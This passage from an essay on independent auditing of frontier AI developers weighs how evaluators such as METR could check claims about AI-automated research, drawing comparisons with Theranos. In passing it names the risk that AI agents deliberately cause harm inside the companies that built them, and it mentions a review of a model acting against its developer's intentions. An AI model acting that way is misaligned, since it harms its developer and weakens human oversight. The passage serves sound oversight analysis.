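The calculation works only if the evaluator draws from a complete list. A developer could leave awkward tasks off it, much as Theranos staff planned to remove tests from visitors' orders. The evaluator could compare the list with the computing bills and ask about any project that used a lot of computing but isn't listed.

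To catch a developer that understates what its AI does, the evaluator would also have to sample tasks that the company credits to people and check how much of the work agents did. The arithmetic is the same. In both cases, the two sides should agree beforehand on how much help counts as substantial. Otherwise they will argue about it once the results are in.

### Proposals for auditors and for measurements

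*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest proposal for this kind of access. Independent experts would verify developers' safety and security claims using non-public information, including model internals, training processes, computing allocation and staff interviews. Auditors would also choose their own measures and criteria, since checking only what a company has preselected would leave the company in control.

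Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. The public would get a summary or a redacted report. The full report would go to the board, and in some cases a regulator, whereas Theranos's directors received no comparable report.

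The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice. Level 2, the near-term goal for leading developers, uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. This matters for the comparison with Theranos because a level 2 audit could catch a careless exaggeration but might not catch a developer willing to forge its logs.

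An audit of safety and security claims could miss a claim to investors about productivity. But it would probably cover the speed of research at a company such as Anthropic, because the company's safety thresholds depend on that speed.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes figures that developers and outsiders could track over time, including how researchers spend their working hours, how many researchers there are, how the company divides its computing among uses, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. The researchers want several figures tracked together because they consider no single one reliable.

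Such figures would be useful against a dishonest developer because they should be consistent with one another, and faking five consistent figures is harder than faking one. For example, if a company says that agents now do half of its experiments, its researchers should be spending less time running experiments and its agents should be using more computing power.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect each company's secrets, but they would also conceal one company's exaggeration, so an official would still have to examine the individual figures. The proposal lists things to measure, and nobody has yet shown how well those measurements would expose a false claim.

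### What evaluators have tried

METR described its early evaluations as informal pilots in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments from developers. By 2026 it was working under several different sets of terms.

| Review by METR | What METR could use | What developers could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide risk report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence at four companies | Decide which non-public evidence became public |
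| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | The model, for 10 business days | Review and edit |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact or veto |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews at Anthropic | Redact non-public information |

The May report concerned the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them. METR gave each company a private report but no editorial control over the public one. It also surveyed 349 technical staff about how they used AI at work. The previous year, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described plans to assess whole companies regularly and combine the results, because a test of one model can miss risks elsewhere in the business.

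The Opus 5.5 evaluation dealt more directly with research claims. METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR ran five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR said this work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final wording.

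Anthropic formally had even more control over the October review, which dealt with misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing. It made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but readers still don't know what would have happened if those conclusions had been damning.

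In its May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR published its view that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the staff survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much about the overall risk.

METR's eleven-week study of research acceleration came closest to what the Theranos record suggests a checker needs. According to the summary quoted by thezvi, METR saw test scores, computing data, how Anthropic attributed progress to particular staff, what it spent on running agents, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. The interviews had a predefined scope that excluded especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. No random sample of complete research logs appears in the summary, but Anthropic redacted the detailed list, so one may have been included.

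That study therefore tested a claim about the company's overall pace much better than it could have tested who did the work on a given project. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what was left out.

### Evaluators with a desk

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, but METR can publicly disagree with them.

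Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the part of the August risk report on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters describes a middle tier whose members will see more than SecureBio and will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions.

These terms came out of a dispute over editorial independence, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly promised to embedded evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks, who said both companies were seeking strict editorial control over the evaluators as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

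The right to contest a redaction publicly is an improvement, but METR still cannot show readers the passage and let them judge. An official who could read the full version and had to keep it confidential, as the FDA did, might settle such disputes. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi endorses the idea. Giving a secret to Congress would be riskier than giving it to the FDA, because the Constitution protects members who reveal one in debate.

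### Could evaluators leak the secrets?

Developers worry that evaluators will carry what they learn to rivals. Reuters reports that two measures are under discussion, having the developer's employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Observers would be a bad idea in interviews, since few employees would criticise their company in front of a colleague sent to watch. A ban on simultaneous work seems more reasonable, though evaluators are already scarce and each could then work at only one developer at a time.

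Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But evaluators can have security problems too. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

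How much secret information a check exposes depends on what the evaluator needs to verify. To check who did a piece of research, for example, an evaluator can read the logs on a company computer and doesn't need a copy of the model's weights. The logs would still reveal some training methods, so some risk remains. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already accept similar risks with financial auditors, potential buyers, and the specialists they hire to break into their systems.

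Secrecy rules can also keep staff from talking to evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions unless the company has told them in writing what they can share. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews.

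### Who pays, and who is qualified?

The staff time required is probably the weakest objection to outside checks for the largest developers. METR's acceleration study took its staff roughly half a person-year, and Anthropic's researchers also had to gather data and explain it. Their time is valuable, but a company of Anthropic's size can spare it.

Who pays the evaluator matters more, because an evaluator with a large contract elsewhere in the company it is checking has an obvious reason to be lenient. Anthropic will pay Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is to act as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing this kind of tie.

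METR avoids much of this problem by taking no payment, but it depends on developers for access and could fear offending them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standardising terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and making people wait before they move between auditing and industry. They also want a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for accountants after the Enron scandal.

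Inspectors whom the company doesn't pay still need access, though. Kevin Hunter worked for Walgreens, not Theranos, but Holmes kept him out of the laboratory.

The shortage of qualified people is more serious. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He expects the six to fall behind on reading and miss whatever they don't get to.

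His objection holds if METR has to watch everything at once, but random sampling answers much of it when the task is to check a single claim about who did the research. Twenty randomly drawn tasks have about the same chance of exposing a common deception whether the developer completed 1,000 tasks that year or 100,000. Six people could read twenty logs properly, but they would have to choose the logs at random, because the ones at the top of the pile may not be representative.

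AI evaluation is also a young science. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it was "very difficult" to learn much from tests about how a model behaves in other settings. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in public models. Reading the logs of finished projects avoids some of this difficulty, because the evaluator only has to establish what people and agents did, not predict what a model will do next.

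Brundage and colleagues think even a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want it to lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so an evaluator who had checked its research in June would have needed to start again before the end of summer.
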